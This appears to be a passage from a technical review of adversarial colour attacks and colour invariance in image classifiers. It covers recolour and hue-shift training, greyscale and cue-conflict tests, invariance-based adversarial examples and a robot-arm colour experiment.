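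Laidlaw and Feizi's results come closest to a controlled comparison, because they used the same network, starting point and batch recipe for every attack. Clean accuracy fell by 3.5 points with recolour training, 7.4 with noise training and 9.5 with StAdv training. But a small drop can also mean that the training attack was weak, as with Dai and colleagues' ten-step recolouring, which left clean accuracy at 94.88%.

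On SVHN, combined training scored 3.1 points higher on clean images than noise training. A house number means the same in any colour, so the network loses nothing by ignoring hue. The choice of loss may also account for some of the gain, because the noise-trained baseline used the TRADES loss and combined training used Mądry and colleagues' loss.

### Networks trained on grey pictures

Laidlaw and Feizi also trained two networks that convert every picture to greyscale before classifying it. They did this to test whether greyscale would block the recolouring attack, but the results also give evidence about how much the networks use colour.

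| Accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | Clean | Recolouring in CIELUV | Recolouring in RGB | Noise | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, colour input | 92.2 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Undefended, grey input | 88.3 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Recolour-trained, colour input | 88.7 | 45.8 | 43.5 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Recolour-trained, grey input | 85.8 | 38.9 | 40.8 | 4.2 | 2.5 |

Removing colour lowers clean accuracy by 3.9 points without adversarial training and by 2.9 points with recolour training. If recolour training had made the network stop using colour, removing colour should not have lowered accuracy at all. The recolour-trained network therefore seems to still benefit from colour, though perhaps slightly less than the network without adversarial training. The one-point difference is weak evidence of that reduction. With 10,000 test images, sampling error alone is about 0.6 points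 for a comparison of four scores, and variation between random seeds would add to it.

Recolour training lowers clean accuracy by 3.5 points for the colour network and by 2.5 points for the grey one, which cannot use colour. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from adversarial training in general, and only about one point might come from using colour less.

Training a separate network only on grey pictures doesn't show how much a colour network relies on colour, though. The grey network learns to make the most of outline, shading and texture, so its score measures how well a classifier can do without colour. A colour network might rely heavily on blue backgrounds to recognise ships even if a grey network can learn to recognise them by their hulls.

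To measure how much a network relies on a cue, the developer has to change the input after training. Aydin and colleagues report that converting the test images to greyscale lowered accuracy from 93.7% to 86.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.6% to 79.5% on a set of ImageNet-style competition images, and they don't mention any retraining. The 7.4-point loss on CIFAR-10 is nearly twice the 3.9-point gap between Laidlaw and Feizi's networks, although the architectures differ. The loss probably overstates reliance on colour, because grey images are unfamiliar to a network trained in colour, which may itself cause errors.

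An informative experiment would combine the two designs by testing two colour networks, one undefended and one recolour-trained, on colour and grey versions of the same pictures. If, for example, the undefended network lost 7 points of accuracy on grey input and the recolour-trained one lost 1, the training would have reduced reliance on colour. Laidlaw and Feizi's table does not include this comparison.

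### Why greyscale did not stop the recolouring attack

Greyscale conversion blocks only changes that leave lightness unchanged. ReColorAdv can also change lightness by up to 6 units out of 100 in CIELUV, enough to move a mid-grey pixel from level 119 to about 134 or 104. Greyscale conversion preserves this change of about 15 levels, which is nearly twice the usual noise limit of 8.

The attack can add or weaken edges in the grey picture as well as brighten or darken the whole of it. Suppose a red car and the green hedge behind it have the same lightness, so they merge into one grey. Because the colour function treats red and green separately, it can lighten the red and darken the green, which creates an edge of up to 30 levels. In another picture it can weaken an edge that the classifier needs. The undefended grey network kept 4.1% accuracy under this attack and the undefended colour network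 3.0%, so greyscale gave almost no protection. With recolour training, the grey network did worse than the colour network, at 38.9% against 45.8%.

Some attacks do leave lightness untouched. For example, greyscale conversion completely removes the chroma-shift attack of Aydin and colleagues, who acknowledge this and suggest combining their attack with ordinary pixel noise to get around the defence. Greyscale conversion removes only part of an HSV shift, because the shift keeps the value channel but changes the grey level.

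### Nearly the same accuracy at every hue

Hsiung and colleagues trained with hue shifts across the whole colour wheel. They then varied each of the five semantic edits across its range on selected pictures and plotted the loss. The combined network's loss curves were flatter, smoother and lower than those of the standard and noise-trained networks. Rotating the hue through the full circle hardly changed its loss on these pictures.

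A flat loss curve proves little unless the loss is also low, and low for typical pictures. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% for every picture has a perfectly flat loss of about 2.3. Hsiung and colleagues chose the examples, so the plots show the effect but not how common it is.

The accuracies cover the whole test set. The table shows how many points each network loses between clean pictures and the hue attack.

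| Points lost under the hue attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | SVHN, WideResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 13.4 | 25.2 | 2.1 |
| Noise training | 16.2 | 24.3 | 3.0 |
| Combined training | 1.1 | 9.0 | 0.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the hue search lowers the combined network's accuracy by only 1.1 points. The search may miss some failures, but if the drop really is this small, the network gives almost every picture the same label at every hue, so it rarely if ever uses an object's actual hue to decide between classes.

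The network could still be using colour in other ways. A hue shift moves all colours by the same angle, so a shift of 120 degrees turns a red berry on a green leaf into a green berry on a blue leaf. The network can still use the contrast between berry and leaf. It can also use saturation, within the trained range, to separate a grey ship from a brightly painted truck. Training on hue shifts therefore removes only part of the colour cue, and a grey-input test would show how much the network relies on the rest.

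Full hue invariance also limits accuracy. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of lemons and limes, and shifting the hue of a lemon picture by 40 degrees gives a picture that could be a lime. A hue-invariant network gives both pictures the same label, so it must be wrong about one of them. If the classes differed only in hue, no such network could exceed 50% accuracy. Real lemons and limes also differ somewhat in shape and skin, so the limit would be higher.

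This may be why the ImageNet gap is much larger. Hue is good evidence for ImageNet classes such as lemon, orange and Granny Smith, a green apple. The combined network may have kept some hue information because it helps classify clean images in these classes. Or the ResNet-50 may have been too small to learn a thousand classes at every hue. The scores don't separate these explanations, and they vary a good deal between runs of the attack, which succeeded on 17.7% of correctly classified pictures with a spread of 3.2 points.

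### A robot that chose between two balls at random

The clearest recent measurement of a model that has stopped using colour comes from robotics. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* trained one SmolVLA model on images with random hue shifts over the whole colour wheel and changes in saturation, value, contrast and sharpness, and another on unaltered images. It then tested both in simulation on colour and grey camera images.

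| Tasks completed (%) | Ordinary training, colour | Ordinary training, grey | Colour augmentation, colour | Colour augmentation, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 81.2 | 0.0 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| LIBERO-Object | 89.4 | 10.0 | 89.8 | 90.5 |
| LIBERO-10 | 58.4 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 47.8 |

The augmented model performed as well on grey images as on colour ones, and the paper concludes that it had learned to discard colour. The grey test alone doesn't prove this. The saturation changes multiplied each colour by a random factor between 0 and 4, and a factor near 0 gives a grey picture, so training included some nearly grey images. The model could have learned to classify images without colour while still using it when available.

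A task with a physical robot arm was more decisive. A red ball and a blue ball of the same shape lay in front of the arm, and an instruction named one of them. The model trained without augmentation succeeded in 78.8% of 80 attempts and took the wrong ball only twice. The augmented model succeeded in 48.8% (39 of 80), and in 37 of its 41 failures the arm took the wrong ball, so it chose between the balls about as well as chance.

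Performance on the simulated tasks, the equivalent of clean accuracy, barely reflected the augmented model's reduced ability to use colour. The model scored within two points of the ordinary one on two of the three task sets, because those tasks rarely include two objects that differ only in colour. The same could happen with a classifier on CIFAR-10. No two of its classes differ only in colour, so a network can lose the ability to use hue and still score well.

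With ChromaGuard, the augmentation that leaves hue unchanged, the robot succeeded in 95.0% of attempts. On a harder version with a red and a pink object, the model trained with ChromaGuard succeeded in 82.5% of attempts, compared with 50.0% for the model trained with hue shifts. However, keeping hue fixed doesn't give a model an ability it lacked. A second model, π0.5, often picked the object of the wrong colour even without augmentation, and training with hue fixed raised its success rate only from 47.5% to 51.3%, well within the margin of error.

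### Conflicting textures and shapes

The standard way to test whether a network relies on texture is the cue-conflict test. Geirhos and colleagues, who also built Stylized-ImageNet, used style transfer to make pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When asked to name the object, people mostly chose the class that matched the shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly chose the one that matched the texture. The researchers concluded that such networks have a texture bias.

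The usual score is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers}+\text{texture answers}}$$

Suppose a network labels 200 pictures, each with the shape of one class and the texture of another, and gives 60 shape answers, 20 texture answers and 120 answers that match neither. Its shape bias is 75%, because the score counts only the 80 answers that match one of the cues. A developer should report the number of answers that match neither cue alongside the score.

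Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion. They point out that the transferred textures also carry colour and fragments of shape, so an answer that matches the texture class may be based on either. The style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture takes up more of the picture. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. A forced choice between two cues also measures which one dominates when they conflict, but a network may need a different cue on ordinary pictures.

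They instead weaken one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. They used 800 pictures from 16 broad classes. They cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges to reduce texture, and converted the picture to grey to remove colour. Twenty people saw the same pictures for 200 milliseconds each. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

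| Accuracy kept (%) | 3 × 3 pieces shuffled | 6 × 6 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP (trained on pictures with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more from shuffling small pieces than from smoothing, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. That is a fair reading, but no filter removes texture completely, and the smoothing left about half of it by their own measures. They also picked most of the pictures because a ResNet-50 classified them confidently, which favours pictures with strong cues of the kind a ResNet-50 uses.

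Texture-trained classifiers need both cue-conflict and smoothing tests. Stylized-ImageNet and the cue-conflict pictures are both made with style transfer, so a network trained on restyled photographs has already seen images similar to the test, which may explain part of a high shape bias. Smoothing the test pictures is a more independent check. If a texture-trained network loses less accuracy than an ordinary one under smoothing, and no more when small patches are shuffled, it probably depends less on texture.

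Neither test can replace a test of colour. *The Shape of Events* (2026) includes a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet that had a strong shape bias but was only about as robust to hue rotation as an ordinary network. A developer who finds a high shape bias after style training still has to test the model on images with shifted hues.

### Predictions that stay the same when the label changes

An edit can also cause the opposite error to an ordinary adversarial example, by changing the true label while the model's prediction stays the same. Robust accuracy doesn't count this error. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, calls such cases invariance-based adversarial examples, and found that classifiers trained to resist Lp noise were more vulnerable to them than undefended ones.

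Tramèr and colleagues extend the argument in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They found invariance-based examples within the Lp limits where the best classifiers were provably robust. They show that robustness to large changes, measured by a norm that doesn't match human perception, necessarily makes a classifier's decisions too invariant. Even training within conservative limits had this effect in their experiments.

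The same reasoning applies to colour. Let $S(x)$ be the set of allowed edits of picture $x$, and $F$ the classifier. Suppose that $S(x)$ contains a picture $x'$ that people would label differently, so $y'\neq y$. If $F$ is correct on $x$ and robust over all of $S(x)$, then

$$F(x')=F(x)=y\neq y'.$$

The successful training therefore causes the classifier to misclassify $x'$, although a robustness test that keeps the original label would count this answer as correct.

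How often this happens depends on the size of the allowed set. ReColorAdv with a limit of 0.06 can't turn a lemon into a lime, so a network can withstand it and still separate the two by colour. This is consistent with the 2.9 points that colour still contributed after recolour training. Any attack that can shift hue around the whole colour wheel can turn a lemon into a lime. In their HSV form, such attacks are safe only if every class in the dataset can plausibly come in every colour.

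A hue sweep is a simple way to check whether a network is too invariant to colour, since hue has only one setting. The tester takes a few dozen pictures from classes where colour might matter and renders each one at 36 hues, ten degrees apart. People label every version without knowing the original class, and the tester compares the hues at which their labels change with the hues at which the network's do. If people call a fruit a lemon at hues from 45 to 65 degrees and a lime from 75 to 130, but the network labels it a lemon at every hue, the network is too invariant for this class.

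A useful number for the whole sample is the share of label-changing edits that leave the prediction unchanged:

$$\text{excess invariance}=\frac{\text{edits where people's label changes and the prediction does not}}{\text{edits where people's label changes}}$$

The tester should compute it for the undefended network too, because an ordinary classifier may also miss some of these changes, and only the increase is due to the colour training.

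### Finding the classes where colour matters

Average accuracy can barely change even when a few classes get much worse. If colour decides the label for 20 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and accuracy in those classes falls from 75% to 45%, the average falls by only 0.6 points. The developer should therefore compare accuracy class by class before and after colour training, and check whether the model has started to confuse similar classes, such as two species of finch or ripe and unripe tomatoes.

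Classifying flowers depends less on colour than one might expect. Burgert and colleagues found that converting pictures to grey caused only a minor drop in performance for a ResNet-50 trained on Flowers102, a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, apparently because petal shape and arrangement carry most of the information. Grey input caused a substantial drop on most of the five medical datasets they tested, but not on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Performance also fell on satellite and aerial pictures, probably because colour helps identify land cover.

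The developer can choose the classes more reliably by training one network on colour pictures and another on grey ones, then listing the classes where the network trained on grey does much worse. Separately trained networks suit this task because the goal is to find which labels need colour regardless of the network. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures per class, so the standard error for one class is about 6 points at 75% accuracy. With a thousand classes, some will drop by 15 points by chance. Grouping related classes, such as all the fruits, reduces this noise. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test pictures per class and a standard error of about one point.

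Scores from datasets with different numbers of classes need rescaling before anyone compares them. Burgert and colleagues set chance accuracy to 0 and accuracy on the original pictures to 1:

$$\text{accuracy kept}=\frac{a-c}{a_0-c}$$

The share of above-chance accuracy that a model keeps is $(a - c)/(a_0 - c)$, where $a$ is accuracy on the altered pictures, $a_0$ is accuracy on the originals and $c$ is chance accuracy. Aydin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from 93.7% to 86.3% on grey input, so it kept (86.3 − 10)/(93.7 − 10), or 91%.

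To test whether a network can classify by colour alone, the tester shuffles all the pixels of a picture at random, which destroys shape and texture but keeps every colour. A network that scores well above chance on such pictures can identify some classes this way. If the undefended network scored 25% on ten classes and the one trained against colour attacks scored 10%, which is chance, the training would have removed that ability. Burgert and colleagues found that ordinary networks lose nearly all their accuracy when only colour remains, so even the undefended network may score too close to chance for the test to show a difference. The shuffled pictures are also unlike anything in the training set. A safer variant trains a small classifier on the average colour of each picture, which measures how well the dataset's colours predict its labels.

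Burgert and colleagues also disrupt colour by shuffling the red, green and blue channels, but this test is unsuitable after hue training. Rotating the three channels by one place is the same as shifting the hue by 120 degrees. Training on the whole colour wheel already includes such images, so the network would pass whether or not it still used saturation or colour contrast. Grey input is a better test, provided that the training didn't reduce saturation to zero.

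### A misleading cue or lost information

Whether a network should ignore colour depends on why colour predicted the label. In a typical photo collection, ships come with blue water and frogs with green leaves. A network that relies on blue to recognise ships will fail at sunset or in a dry dock, even without an attacker. Training it on shifted hues removes that shortcut. People kept 99.9% of their accuracy on such pictures without colour in Burgert and colleagues' grey test. On SVHN, where colour has nothing to do with the digit, the network trained on hue shifts was more accurate on clean pictures than the one trained on noise alone.

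One reason to keep the cue is that colour is sometimes part of what the label means. Pathologists stain tissue so that colour will distinguish its parts, and a tomato's colour is most of the evidence for its ripeness. Burgert and colleagues cite a caution from Lucieri and colleagues that pushing a network towards shape may be counterproductive for medical images, where the cues are entangled. Even on CIFAR-10, where no class is defined by colour, an undefended network trained with colour makes a third fewer errors than one trained without it (7.8% against 11.7%). Some of that advantage may come from shortcuts such as blue water. But a shortcut that holds in every picture the classifier will be given is useful, and a developer who expects no attacker has little reason to give it up.

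Whether the model should stop using colour can also be decided class by class. The label of each picture is known during training, so the search can use a different hue limit for each class, with the whole wheel for trucks and perhaps ten degrees for lemons. The network then has to classify a truck correctly in any colour, but it can still use yellow as evidence for a lemon. The recipes for HSV shifts and combined training use the same hue range for every class, although Shamsabadi and colleagues' ColorFool attack already does something similar by region. The limits would come from people's answers in a hue sweep, which show the range of hues over which they keep the same label.
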